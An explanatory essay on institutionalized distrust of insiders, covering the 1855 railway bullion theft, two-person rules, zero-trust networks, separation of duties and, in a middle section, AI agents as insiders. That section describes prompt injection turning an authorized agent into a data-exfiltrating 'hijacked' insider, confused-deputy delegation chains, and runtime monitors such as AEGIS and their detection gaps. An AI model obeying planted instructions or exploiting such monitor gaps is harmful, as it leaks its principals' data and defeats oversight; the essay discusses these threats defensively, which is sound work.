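# Zero-Trust Architecture, Separation of Duties and Two-Person Rules: Institutionalized Distrust and the Review of AI-Generated Plans

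## What it means to design for a hostile insider

An *insider* is a person or program with legitimate access to something an organization wants to protect, such as a bank teller, a missile officer, or software logged in to a payroll system. Locks and fences do little against insiders, who are allowed past them. Banks, armed forces and computer departments have therefore adopted rules that stop any one insider from doing serious harm alone, and they apply these rules to everyone in a role, however trusted. The rules rest on the *hostile-insider assumption* that any one insider may be acting against the organization, though not all of them at once, since nothing could protect an organization from its entire staff. *Institutionalized distrust* is suspicion of this kind, built into rules and involving no judgment about any individual.

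Three practices assume that an insider may be hostile: zero-trust architecture in computer networks, separation of duties in finance, and the two-person rule in nuclear command and many other places. A railway theft in Victorian England illustrates most of the ideas behind them.

### The bullion safes of 1855

On the night of 15 May 1855, three boxes of gold left London Bridge for Paris in the guard's van of a South-Eastern Railway train. They travelled in iron safes with two locks each. According to the British Transport Police, the railway entrusted the keys to staff in London and Folkestone and to the captain of the cross-channel steamer. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, writes that one key was kept in London and the other in Folkestone so that nobody could open a safe on the train. At Boulogne, one box weighed forty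 pounds less than it had in London. In Paris, the merchants found lead shot instead of gold, a loss of about £12,000.

William Pierce, a former railway employee, and Edward Agar, a professional thief, planned the robbery. They recruited two insiders, William Tester, a clerk in the traffic superintendent's office, and James Burgess, a guard with thirteen years' service. Agar later gave evidence against the other three, and *The Great Train Robbery* (Willmore, 2025) transcribes *The Times*'s long coverage of the trial in January 1857. After a key went missing on one of the boats, the railway had Chubb, the locksmiths, alter the locks. Tester handled the letters to Chubb, and he brought the new keys to a beer shop near the station, where Agar took a wax impression of one. To find the other key, Agar sent himself a box of sovereigns under a false name and watched a clerk at Folkestone fetch the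 safe key from a cupboard. He and Pierce returned another day, waited until the clerks went out to meet the boat, and copied the key while the office was empty. Agar then rode with Burgess seven or eight times to try his copies in the lock. Tester changed the guards' rota so that Burgess kept the mail train through May.

The usual account, in which the railway held two keys apart and insiders helped thieves to copy them, is correct but incomplete. Trial evidence suggests that the staff may have let the two-key rule lapse before the robbery. Agar said that he once saw a Folkestone clerk lock a safe with a key that hung from the same label as another, which he took to be the second key. But Agar was a convict testifying against his accomplices, and the prosecution itself told the jury not to believe him without corroboration. Mr. Chubb, a better witness, inspected the safes after the robbery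 and found all the second locks so corroded that the keys would not open them, apparently "for want of use". If he was right about how long they had been in that state, the gold had been travelling behind a single working lock.

The case illustrates two more terms. *Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access its present task needs. Tester's task was to write to a locksmith, which did not require him to have the keys. *Collusion* is cooperation between parties who were separated so that each would check the other. A clerk who decides which guard takes which train is some check on the guards, unless he is working with one of them. Every rule that relies on a second person is vulnerable to collusion, so the protection it gives depends on how likely the two are to collude.

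*Zero-trust architecture* is a computer network design in which being inside the network does not grant access, and software checks requests against a policy. Older networks had a strong outer wall, but anyone who got behind it could try the locks at leisure, as Agar did in the guard's van on his trips with Burgess. Under a zero-trust design, even the guard would need authorization to open the safe, for that shipment and at that time.

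*Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive process so that no one party can carry it out and conceal it alone. In a bank, the employee who enters a payment does not also release it or check the books afterwards. The railway partly separated duties when weighing the boxes. Staff in London weighed them, French agents at Boulogne weighed them again, and nobody on the train controlled both records, which is why the theft came to light within two days despite the lead shot. There was too little separation in the superintendent's office, where one clerk dealt with the locksmith, the new keys and the rota.

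The *two-person rule*, or two-person control, requires two authorized people to perform an act together. The second person must be present for anything to happen, rather than inspecting the work later or handling the next stage. No such rule applied in the van. The under-guard on the mail train testified that he did not see Burgess between London and Dover. Thieves would have had to bribe, fool or overpower a second guard beside the safes. The lack of a second person can matter just as much in computing. Pedersen cites Terry Childs, who in 2008 was the only administrator with the access keys to San Francisco's city network and at first refused to surrender them, even from jail.

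### Insiders who are not hostile

Some of the railway's staff unwittingly helped the thieves, either through carelessness or because they were deceived. One Folkestone clerk admitted that he had known the office to stand empty, perhaps a dozen times. Another fetched the safe key in front of Agar because he believed he was serving a customer named Archer. A railway police inspector warned the booking clerk Thomas Sharman that Agar was a suspicious character, but Sharman then met Agar in the company of Tester, whom he thought respectable, and told the inspector that he must have been misinformed. A colleague's good name had dispelled a correct suspicion. This is a fair argument for institutionalized distrust, because a rule that kept the keys from all visitors would have worked whoever their friends were.

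Coerced insiders are a harder problem because two-person control assumes that at least one of the two is free to refuse. In 1983 six armed men raided a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, where two guards each held keys and part of the vault combination. An employee had told the gang who the two were. The robbers poured liquid accelerant over both guards and threatened their lives until they gave in, then left with about £26 million in gold and diamonds. At the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, kidnappers seized relatives of two officials who held vault keys, and the officials let the robbers in after closing time. In both robberies, neither keyholder was free to refuse. Pedersen reviewed the early literature and found employers asking for honesty, integrity and prudence in such staff, but nothing about how they would respond to threats against their families. Vetting for honesty does not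 prevent coercion. A time lock, which keeps a vault shut until a set hour even for someone with the right combination, at least stops a hostage from opening it early.

Controls also differ in when they act. A lock is meant to *prevent* an act, while a second weighing *detects* it afterwards. Detection can also *deter*, provided the insider expects to be traced. In 1855 the weighing revealed the loss almost at once but did not identify the thief. The railway maintained until December that the robbery had happened in France. The police questioned Burgess, a man of good character, and learned nothing from him. The arrests came some eighteen months after the theft, and only because Pierce withheld money that Agar had left for the mother of his child, who then went to the authorities. An insider who foresaw that delay would not have been much deterred by the weighing. According to the Science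 Museum Group's catalogue entry *Bullion box containing lead shot*, the railway responded with a preventive control, building special bullion vans so that gold no longer had to travel with the guard.

### Where the idea comes from

Two-person control was in use on safes by 1855, about a century before the Cold War missile keys to which people often trace it. The political principle behind it is older still. In his essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave, though he did not think every man was one. He remarked that it seemed strange for a maxim to be true in politics and false in fact, and explained that people behave worse in factions than alone because their own side will applaud them. The hostile-insider assumption is likewise a premise for design, so the honesty of most employees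 does not refute it.

James Madison applied the premise to government in *Federalist* No. 51, published in February 1788 to win support for the new American constitution. He argued that each branch needed both the legal means and the personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The motive is easy to overlook. Even with a good lock, a second key-holder is a weak check if refusing brings them no benefit and annoys a colleague.

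Bankers reached the same conclusion through lawsuits. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association reported on the liability of safe-deposit companies, whose customers sometimes claimed that a box had been emptied. Pedersen reprints the committee's suggestions. A company should never keep a key to a box it has rented out. Two people should be present whenever staff open or close the vault, and the renter should be there when an attendant puts the box back. The committee complained of attendants who handled both keys out of the customer's sight, and called this "extreme courtesy". By 1914 one safe-deposit company could tell the courts that its boxes opened only when customer and company acted together. The committee worried more about liability than theft, and its reasoning shows that such rules also protect staff, which is easy to miss when discussing dishonest insiders. A clerk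 who could not have opened the box alone has an answer when a customer accuses him of emptying it.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied these ideas to computing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which set out eight design principles. One is least privilege. Another, "complete mediation", requires a check on every access to every object, and is a clear precursor of zero trust. A third, "separation of privilege", recommends mechanisms that need two keys; the paper's examples are safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons. The paper also calls for protection to be easy to use, so that people apply it routinely.

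### Distrust as a support for trust

Rules like these may strain the relations they govern and hurt morale, but the sociologist Piotr Sztompka (1997) argued that institutionalized distrust can also build trust. Writing about the state in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, he held that democracy creates a culture of trust by institutionalizing distrust at many levels, because accountability, transparency and stable rules give citizens grounds for relying on officials they have never met. He thought the effect was strongest when authorities held this distrust in reserve, as a kind of insurance, and used it sparingly and only after serious breaches.

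This argument is theoretical, and later evidence fits it poorly. Ten years later, *Worrying about Trust* (Sztompka, 2007) observed that trust in rulers and public institutions had been falling steadily while democracy spread. If institutionalized distrust produces trust, we would expect trust to have risen. One explanation Sztompka listed was that the courts and auditors meant to hold officials to account work badly. This would reconcile the decline with the paradox, since checks that exist only on paper protect nobody. But he offered it as one hypothesis among many and thought the field was far from a confirmed theory.

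The condition about sparing use also needs some adjustment before it fits a vault, because a two-key rule is useless unless it applies at every opening. The employer can instead be sparing with accusations. Staff who turn two keys every morning are not under suspicion in any way that need trouble them, but if a manager calls for a second key-holder only when a particular clerk is on duty, staff can tell that the manager suspects that clerk. On this reading, Sztompka's argument supports constant, impersonal rules, with investigations kept for real breaches. This extends his claim by analogy, and his own evidence does not cover it.

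### Four kinds of evidence that a control works

The most direct way to find out whether a control works is to attack it. Shaya Potter, Steven Bellovin and Jason Nieh built a system in which an administrator's change to a computer takes effect only if a second administrator independently makes the same change. Pedersen reports that they asked users to plant a back door, a hidden way in, by any method they chose. No two users planted the same one, so the system caught them all. But an attack test covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try, and these users were not working together. The design has no defence against two administrators who agree on the same back door beforehand.

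Comparisons of incidents have the great advantage of involving real criminals, but they seldom isolate the effect of a rule. Banks in the United States reported over four thousand robberies, burglaries and larcenies in 2014, according to FBI figures that Pedersen cites, and 174 of them involved a vault. Dual control of vaults could explain that low share, about 4 percent, but so could thick steel or the fact that a robber in a hurry goes to the counter. Comparing organizations with and without a rule is similarly difficult, because those that adopt it tend to be careful or to have just been robbed. Incident counts also leave out undetected incidents, which may be numerous among insiders.

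Experiments can deal with the first difficulty. A researcher randomly assigns people to work with or without a second checker, plants some errors or frauds, and counts how many get through. Random assignment removes the concern that organizations with the rule were already more careful. But experiments don't reproduce ordinary working conditions. The participants know they are in a study, the planted frauds are usually far more common than real ones, and nobody's career depends on whether they challenge a colleague. A checker who stays alert for an afternoon may also become less alert after years of seeing only honest transactions.

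For the gravest hazards, the only evidence is often the absence of disasters, which is the weakest of the four kinds. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of seventy years without one is then 0.99 to the power of 70, or about one half. Seventy quiet years are therefore not enough to distinguish a control that makes the event nearly impossible from one that leaves it at 1 percent a year. A quiet record also does not show which safeguard worked. The South-Eastern Railway's second locks, for example, cannot explain any years without trouble after they seized up.

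### AI systems as insiders

An *AI planner* is an AI system that proposes a course of action for others to approve or carry out. A *reviewer*, either a person or another system, accepts or rejects the proposal, and an *executor* carries it out if it is approved. An AI planner with access to an organization's files and tools is an insider by the definition given at the start. The question is which of the conditions that make these rules work for clerks and launch officers also hold for an AI planner, beginning with whether a reviewer can understand its plan well enough to give meaningful approval.

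## Zero-trust architecture: checking each request for access

The outer defense of an older computer network is usually a firewall between the office machines and the internet. In what security engineers call *lateral movement*, an intruder who gets past the firewall takes over one poorly protected machine and uses it to reach others that hold something worth stealing.

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) described this weakness when explaining why Google was giving up its privileged internal network. It added that the network's edge was getting harder to defend because companies were adopting mobile devices and storing data in the cloud. The Jericho Forum had already publicized the case against trusting network location in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, had coined the name "zero trust".

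The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the standard description of the design, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). In it, Rose, Borchert and colleagues ask designers to assume that an attacker is already on the network and treat the organization's own network as no safer than anyone else's. They compare the older arrangement to an airport where staff screen passengers once and then trust everyone in the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate, so that passing any one check gives access to very little.

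### One request, step by step

Suppose a clerk in a human resources department uses a laptop to request access to the personnel database. Rose and colleagues call the requester the *subject*, meaning the combination of user, application and device, so the same clerk on an unknown laptop is a different subject. In one common arrangement, a small client program on the laptop picks up the request, and a gateway sits directly in front of the database, which communicates only with the gateway. The client program and gateway together form the *policy enforcement point*, which opens, monitors and closes connections but does not determine who gets one.

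The client program sends the request to the *policy administrator*, which forwards it to the *policy engine*. The engine grants or refuses access and logs the result. To decide, it uses a record of users and their privileges, the known state of the laptop (whether it has the latest security updates, for instance), and the minimum requirements set by the database's owners. It can also use reports of current attacks and logs of the clerk's past activity. If the engine grants the request, the administrator gives the client program and the gateway what they need to connect, such as a network address and a session key, and encrypted data begins to flow. If the engine refuses, no connection is made, and the laptop may not even be able to detect the database.

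The engine, the administrator and the enforcement point exchange these messages on a separate channel that ordinary machines cannot reach directly. An intruder who controls the clerk's laptop can still make requests but cannot instruct the gateway to let them through.

Approval lasts for a *session* and applies only to the resource requested, so permission to open the personnel database does not include the payroll. During the session, the policy can require a fresh check after a set time, when the clerk asks for something new, or when the clerk's activity looks unusual. The administrator can then pause or end the connection. Rose and colleagues allow the check behind a given transaction to have happened "sometime recently", so a clerk may read many records after one check. The popular slogan "never trust, always verify" therefore slightly overstates how often checks occur.

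### The trust algorithm

Rose and colleagues call the engine's decision procedure the *trust algorithm*, and they classify such algorithms in two ways. A *criteria-based* algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition listed for the resource, while a *score-based* algorithm adds up weighted values for each source of information and compares the total with a threshold. Either kind can be *singular*, judging each request without regard to earlier ones, or *contextual*, taking the subject's recent history into account. In their example, if a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day suddenly opens more than 100, a contextual algorithm may send an alert.

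The table shows how a contextual, score-based algorithm might treat five requests for the personnel database. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Each value runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the weights are in the column headings, and the threshold is 0.85.

| Request | Identity (0.4) | Device (0.3) | Recent behaviour (0.2) | Time and place (0.1) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
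| Honest clerk, up-to-date laptop | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Granted |
| Honest clerk, laptop missing a minor update | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 | Granted |
| Thief with the clerk's password, unknown laptop, at night | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.40 | Refused |
| Clerk's account after 150 records in one day | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | Refused |
| Dishonest clerk copying 25 records a day | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Granted |

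For the laptop with the missing update, the calculation is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.88. The high scores in the other columns make up for the weak device. A criteria-based algorithm that required every update would refuse this request. Because the clerk is honest, that would be a *false denial*, which is when a control refuses a legitimate action. A singular algorithm would have no behaviour column, so with the other three weights scaled up to total 1, the account that had already read 150 records would score 1.00 and continue reading.

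In the last row, the clerk takes 25 records a day, or 750 in thirty working days, and no single day looks different from honest work. A higher threshold does not help, because at 0.90 the engine would refuse the honest clerk with the missing update and still admit the thief. Rose and colleagues expect contextual algorithms to help against an attacker who stays close to normal behaviour. This is plausible if the attacker's behaviour deviates at least slightly, but this clerk's does not.

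Contextual scoring is also in tension with institutionalized distrust, because a behaviour score is a continually updated judgment about one person. Scoring may well catch more thieves, but it is less impersonal than a two-key rule.

### BeyondCorp

Google's system, BeyondCorp, is the best documented early attempt to run a large company this way. Google began the work after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009, according to the web page *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) explains how Google built the system.

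Google's engineers sorted access into tiers of increasing sensitivity. Each resource has a minimum tier, and software assigns each device a maximum tier. A device can reach a resource only if its tier is at least as high as the resource's. Osborn and colleagues give the example of a catering company, where the delivery crew need the address of a wedding but don't need access to the billing system. A company laptop that lacks some minor updates drops to a middle tier. A laptop with a reported infection can reach only the services that repair it, and one reported stolen can't reach anything. Google checks that the user is present more often on devices that can open more sensitive data.

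These checks depend on knowing the state of every device. Google's inventory drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. The software calculates each device's tier in advance, which allowed Google to block phones vulnerable to Stagefright, an Android flaw, before they requested access. It also means that access decisions rest on a device's last known state. Updates usually reached the gateways in under a second, but they could take several minutes when Google had to poll a source for changes.

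Google rolled out BeyondCorp gradually. It first had the new system reproduce the old network's rules, then simulated the stricter policy against real traffic to see what would stop working. The simulation revealed services that were still running when staff thought they had been shut down. If a service could not yet comply, engineers granted it an exception with a named owner and an expiry date. Google later said on its page about the system that most of its employees used it every day. This is good evidence that a very large company can operate this way, but it doesn't show how many attacks the system stops.

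### What zero trust limits, and who has measured it

This design makes a stolen password less useful, because the policy can also require a registered device and a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key. It also limits an attacker who takes over one machine to what that machine's user may reach, because the gateways in front of everything else block access. Rose and colleagues claim both benefits, provided the organization implements the design properly. The reasoning is sound, but it does not establish how much theft the design prevents in practice, and they acknowledged in 2020 that measures of its success over older strategies still had to be developed.

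Google's account does not fill the gap. Osborn and colleagues "believe" BeyondCorp has substantially improved security without sacrificing usability, but they do not report the number of attacks before and after. The only improvement they observed was a rise in the share of machines with the latest security updates, a by-product of better record-keeping, and they give no figure for it.

The US government has pushed its agencies toward zero trust since 2021, and their inspectors general, who are independent of the managers they audit, have begun to check on progress. TIGTA, the inspector general for the federal tax service, published *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing Zero Trust Data Principles* in 2026. The IRS had rated itself at the lowest of four stages on the government's zero-trust maturity scale for five of eight data functions. TIGTA reviewed five of the eight and agreed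 with those ratings. By October 2025 the IRS had brought 41 of its 187 data repositories into its central inventory. It had encrypted the systems it ranked as critical, and TIGTA found no problems in a random sample of 50 of them. The IRS then cancelled further encryption because the Treasury's priorities were changing, which left 126 lower-ranked systems unencrypted. It planned to resume in fiscal year 2026.

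The same auditors looked at how the IRS protected its encryption keys. Staff needed access cards to log on to the servers that held the keys, and they kept the cards in locked cabinets. Nobody had changed the cabinet combinations as required, because the staff responsible did not know about the rule. At two sites, employees let the auditors into the restricted area without signing the log. The weakness was much like the one at Folkestone in 1855, where a thief had only to watch a clerk fetch the safe key from a cupboard.

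Other audits have examined adoption. The CPSC Office of Inspector General (2026) hired an accounting firm to assess how far the Consumer Product Safety Commission had met the federal requirements. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) aimed to determine whether the Defense Department had drawn up the strategy and plans that Congress required. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General credits its department with progress on identity management but says that full adoption needs sustained coordination and investment. Audits like these are useful because they can show that a control is missing, but they are not designed to estimate how many intrusions a complete one would prevent.

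Surveys are weaker evidence still. Security Magazine's *Progress report on federal zero trust adoption* (2022) describes a survey of 300 federal employees commissioned by General Dynamics Information Technology, a contractor that sells technology services to the government. The company has an interest in the answers, and employees' opinions of their own agency's progress are a poor substitute for inspection. The tax service's low rating of itself, which auditors then confirmed, deserves more weight.

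NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, a practical guide, describes zero trust as a set of principles rather than specifications an organization can comply with. Two organizations can both claim to have it and share few controls, so a study comparing organizations with and without it would be hard to interpret. An attack test would be more informative. Testers could start with one employee's password, or control of one laptop, and count the resources they reached before and after the organization adopted zero trust. Such tests have their usual limits, but the result would measure lateral movement directly.

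### Where the design breaks

Rose and colleagues list seven threats to a zero-trust system, one of which covers stolen credentials and insiders. They acknowledge that a malicious employee, or a thief with an employee's credentials and laptop, can still open whatever the employee's job allows. Zero trust keeps the human resources clerk out of the payment system, but it cannot block access to the personnel records without stopping the clerk's work. The engine can only infer bad intent from behaviour, which the patient thief in the table deliberately kept ordinary.

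The policy engine is itself a target. Zero-trust architecture places less trust in thousands of users, but it relies heavily on the few people who maintain the engine. An administrator who can edit the engine's rules can grant access to any resource, by mistake or on purpose, and a compromised policy administrator can connect a device that the engine would have refused. Rose and colleagues propose logging and auditing every configuration change, which detects abuse but does not prevent it. Prevention would require a second administrator to agree to each change, so a zero-trust network needs a two-person rule for the same reason that San Francisco's city network did.

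To judge behaviour, an organization must store information about its network traffic, which creates a separate risk because an attacker who reads it learns how the network is structured. The tool that holds the access policies is even more useful to an attacker because it shows which accounts can open the most valuable data. Monitoring is also limited because much of the traffic may be encrypted in a way the organization cannot read, so it can monitor those messages only by their source, destination and timing.

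Since nothing connects without the engine's approval, an outage can stop an entire organization. An attacker might flood the engine with traffic, or the cloud company that hosts it might take it offline by accident. Zero-trust products also often exchange data in proprietary formats, which can make it very expensive for a customer to leave a supplier that has a security failure. Google allowed an extremely small group of maintainers to restore an earlier state of the system in an emergency. This is sensible, but it gives those few people exceptional power, and an insider could try to provoke such an emergency.

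Bad data can do similar damage without an attacker. Osborn and colleagues found that typing errors, transposed serial numbers and missing entries were common in device records. Repairs often caused errors, because a technician who moves a part from one laptop to another can leave a single record describing two machines. They warn that mismatches in a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they needed. Google ran artificial records with known correct answers through the system to catch such errors. Rose and colleagues expect any new installation to deny some legitimate requests while administrators tune its criteria or weights. They also warn that constant prompts to log in again can wear users out.

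### AI agents with valid credentials

The last threat on the NIST list concerns software, including artificial intelligence, that manages security in place of a human administrator. Rose and colleagues worried that an attacker might trick such a program into doing something the attacker had no right to do, and that the program might face an easier login than a person would. This was a specialist concern in 2020, but it now applies to ordinary office work because companies use *AI agents*, AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Such an agent both plans and executes its actions, often with no reviewer checking the plan first.

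Valente and Zalewski (2026), in *Beyond Zero*, argue that agents undermine BeyondCorp's assumptions that users are people, that they work at human speed and that the application is the right unit of trust. Both work in security at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and they write that having to authorize tens of millions of simultaneous machine actions per second is straining its older infrastructure. They also describe *ambient authority*, in which an agent receives all of its user's permissions. Those permissions have to cover the user's whole job and often exceed it. An agent asked to summarize one report needs permission only to read that report, so ambient authority plainly violates least privilege.

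Their proposal makes a separate decision about each action on each piece of data, rather than about access to a whole application. It has a fixed layer of rules, which they call the floor, and above it an AI system that considers who the user is, what the user is currently assigned to do, how sensitive the data is and what else the user and agent have done recently. The system can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as requiring a written reason, the touch of a security key or a manager's approval. For serious risks, it can use *containment*, which withdraws some or all of the user's access. To keep delays short, the software works out much of the information it needs before anyone makes a request.

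In one worked example, an agent called SalesGenie has permission to read sales reports and tries to open a highly confidential strategy document in Google Drive. Under BeyondCorp, the request succeeds because the agent and the person directing it both have valid credentials and use an authorized machine. Beyond Zero challenges the request because this person handles only financial-services accounts in the Northeast, and a rule requires a relevant work assignment for documents of this kind. The user must confirm that the agent's action was intended and then get approval from the team that owns the document. These steps check one specific access instead of relying on a general permission. If the user fails these challenges, the system contains the user.

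SalesGenie is a hypothetical case, and Valente and Zalewski report no measurements of their design, such as detection rates, false-denial rates or timing. They predict that software will refer only a tiny percentage of containment decisions to people and make the rest alone, so the rate of false denials matters a great deal to anyone who might lose access to their work. They also expect the AI system to waive challenges that it rates as unnecessary. An attacker who fooled it could then get in without passing checks that the fixed rules require, which would not be possible if the AI could only add checks to those rules.

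In *Agentic-ZTA*, Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built a policy engine in which AI agents make the whole access decision. Three agents examine identity, cryptographic certificates and known threats, and any of them can refuse a request outright. If all three approve, further agents contribute to a weighted score, which the engine compares with a threshold. This combines the criteria-based and score-based methods. On the researchers' own testbed, the engine was right 95.0 percent of the time, and its errors included both wrongful approvals and false denials. At that rate, an organization handling 1,000 requests a day would get 50 wrong. Roy and colleagues argue that one compromised agent could at worst cause refusals, because approval requires several agents to agree. That holds for the specialist agents, but a single coordinating agent collects their verdicts and issues the final one,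 and its compromise would be as serious as that of any other policy engine.

An agent can be who it claims to be and still be working for somebody else, a problem that better scoring does not settle. Language models do not reliably distinguish their user's instructions from other text they come across while working, and *prompt injection* exploits this by planting commands in a file or web page that the agent will read. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on supercomputers that many research groups share. They call the result a hijacked authorized agent. Its login is valid, and its user is allowed to open every file it touches. If the user belongs to three projects, the agent can read the data of all three, although its task concerns only one. It can then send the data out through its encrypted connection to the company that runs the language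 model. The computing centre has to permit this connection for the agent to work.

Identity checks cannot catch this, since the identity is genuine. Li and colleagues instead gave each agent task-based limits on the files it may read, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may use and the amount of data it may send. Their system, AEGIS, monitors the agent's actions on each machine and can slow, suspend or end the job if the agent exceeds a limit. In their tests, it detected all four kinds of attack they had implemented, typically in under a second, and raised no false alarms on the legitimate work they tried. Those results come from the system's developers, who also chose the attacks. With the task limits alone, detection fell to 75 percent, and it reached 100 percent only when they added patterns of known attacks, which a new attack might not match. AEGIS also acts after the violation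 has begun, so some data may leave before it intervenes.

An agent can do harm without exceeding any single limit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document and later sends a message outside the company. Company policy may allow each step even though the two together leak confidential information. Many policy engines miss the leak because they evaluate each request separately. They also tend to identify only the latest program in a chain of delegation, such as when a person instructs a planning agent that instructs an executing agent. Computer scientists have long known a version of this problem as the *confused deputy*, in which a program with broad authority misuses it at the request of someone with less.

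To limit the risk from delegation, Tallam proposes giving the last agent only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds. If the person may read accounts and send email, but the planning agent may only read accounts, then the executing agent cannot send email, even if a planted instruction tells it to. To judge sequences of actions, the proposed engine records what the agent has already done and checks the plan before any step is taken. In Tallam's own trials, the core of the engine worked as intended and took only a few millionths of a second per decision, but the full system has not yet been tested against a live agent benchmark.

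Even a complete version would govern only which actions an agent may take. An administrator must still foresee which combinations of actions are dangerous and write rules against them. The engine will approve every step of a harmful plan if the plan uses only permissions that the whole chain holds, in an order that no rule forbids.

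## Separation of duties: dividing a financial transaction

Bookkeepers have long known that a series of permitted steps can add up to a theft. Entering a bill, approving it and paying it are all routine, but a clerk who does all three can use a false bill to pay himself. If the duties are divided among several people, he must either recruit a colleague or leave evidence that a colleague could find.

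Accountants usually distinguish four duties. *Authorization* means deciding that a transaction should happen, and *custody* means controlling the money or goods. *Recording* means entering the transaction in the books. *Reconciliation* means comparing the books with something the bookkeeper does not control, such as a bank statement or a count of the stockroom.

### One payment to a supplier

Suppose a company buys forty office chairs for £6,000. The office manager authorizes the purchase and sends the supplier a numbered order. When the chairs arrive, a storekeeper who had no part in choosing the supplier counts them and signs a delivery note. An accounts clerk receives the invoice and records it only if the order, the delivery note and the invoice agree on the quantity and price. Accountants call this a *three-way match*. A finance manager then authorizes the payment, and a cashier, who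 has custody of the company's money, pays it into the bank account listed on the supplier's record. At the end of the month, someone who did none of this compares the bank statement with the books.

When a transaction is divided, different people produce the documents for it. A cashier who wanted to pay for nonexistent chairs would need an order, a delivery note, an invoice and an entry in the books, and cashiers produce none of these. The documents also help after a theft because, unlike the weighings of 1855, they record who carried out each step, which gives investigators a short list of people to question.

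Thieves know this, and most try to falsify the evidence. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers. The perpetrators forged paper documents in 39 percent of cases and altered genuine ones in 33 percent. Only 11 percent of cases involved no attempt at concealment.

### What joining two duties makes possible

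Four duties make six pairs. In each row of the table, one dishonest employee holds two duties and honest colleagues hold the others.

| Duties joined | Fraud this allows | What might still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization and custody | Approves a bill from a company that does not exist and pays it into a private account | The accounts clerk can find no delivery note |
| Authorization and recording | Creates a fake supplier, enters its invoice and approves it, so that the cashier pays in good faith | A stock count finds nothing that matches the purchase |
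| Authorization and reconciliation | Approves a genuine invoice twice, splits the extra payment with the supplier and passes the duplicate at month's end | The accounts clerk notices the same invoice number twice |
| Custody and recording | Sends money to a private account and enters it as a payment to a real supplier | The bank statement shows the wrong account |
| Custody and reconciliation | Takes money, enters nothing and reports that the bank statement agrees with the books | The finance manager sees that the bank holds less than the books show |
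| Recording and reconciliation | Replaces a supplier's bank details with private ones, then signs off the month's payments | The supplier complains that nobody has paid |

Official advice focuses on a few of these combinations. The Australian Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre's *Segregation of duties* tells agencies to keep staff who maintain supplier records from processing invoices, and staff who order goods from confirming their delivery. *Segregation of duties*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, also warns of a fraud that needs no dishonest employee, in which an outsider poses as a known supplier and asks the company to change the supplier's bank details. An employee who handles the whole process alone can fall for this, but dividing the process gives a second person the chance to telephone the real supplier.

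Both agencies advise employers to test the division of duties rather than trust the written procedure. Testers can list each employee's permissions, look for conflicting pairs and try to complete a transaction without the second person. They should also confirm that nobody can be pressured or coerced into bypassing the control. This is harder to test because a clerk who refuses an auditor's pretend demand may still obey a real one from the finance director.

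Small organizations often don't have enough staff to divide the work this way. In the ACFE cases, false or inflated bills were part of 28 percent of frauds at organizations with fewer than 100 employees, compared with 18 percent at larger ones. For forged or diverted payments, the figures were 18 and 8 percent. Missing controls are one of several possible reasons for these differences. In a two-person office, the owner can at least take over reconciliation and read the bank statement before the bookkeeper does.

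### How software enforces the division

In 1987 most research on computer security concerned military secrets. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that the priority for businesses was instead to stop people from falsifying data. Their paper prompted a workshop that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Their proposal became known as the Clark-Wilson model.

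The model has two central ideas. The first is the *well-formed transaction*, which means that users change important data only through approved programs that keep the books consistent. A program that takes £6,000 out of the bank balance, for example, must also take £6,000 off what the company owes its suppliers. The second is separation of duty, which means that a different person carries out each part of an operation. This is necessary because consistent books can still be false. A program can check that two numbers match but not that forty chairs are in the storeroom.

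Nine rules put these ideas into practice. One requires the system to keep a list of which users may run which programs on which data. Another bars anyone who approves entries on that list from running the programs those entries cover. This gives some protection against powerful administrators, who are a weak point of zero-trust networks, though an administrator could still add an accomplice to the list.

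In their 1990 conference paper *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, Nash and Poland showed that the division can be fixed or flexible. Their example is an invoice that must be entered, verified and authorized for payment. Under *static* separation, only clerks enter invoices, only purchasing officers verify them and only supervisors authorize payment. The software only has to check a person's role, but real offices seldom work this way. An idle purchasing officer may help the clerks with a backlog, or a supervisor may verify an especially complicated bill.

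*Dynamic* separation allows this flexibility while keeping the protection. A purchasing officer may enter some invoices and verify others, but may never do both to the same invoice. Nash and Poland proposed enforcing this rule with a label on each invoice that has a space for each step. When an officer named Shaw enters an invoice, the software writes Shaw's name in the first space. If Shaw then tries to verify it, the software finds the name and rejects the attempt. If someone later changes the price, the software can clear the names from the affected steps so that staff must repeat them.

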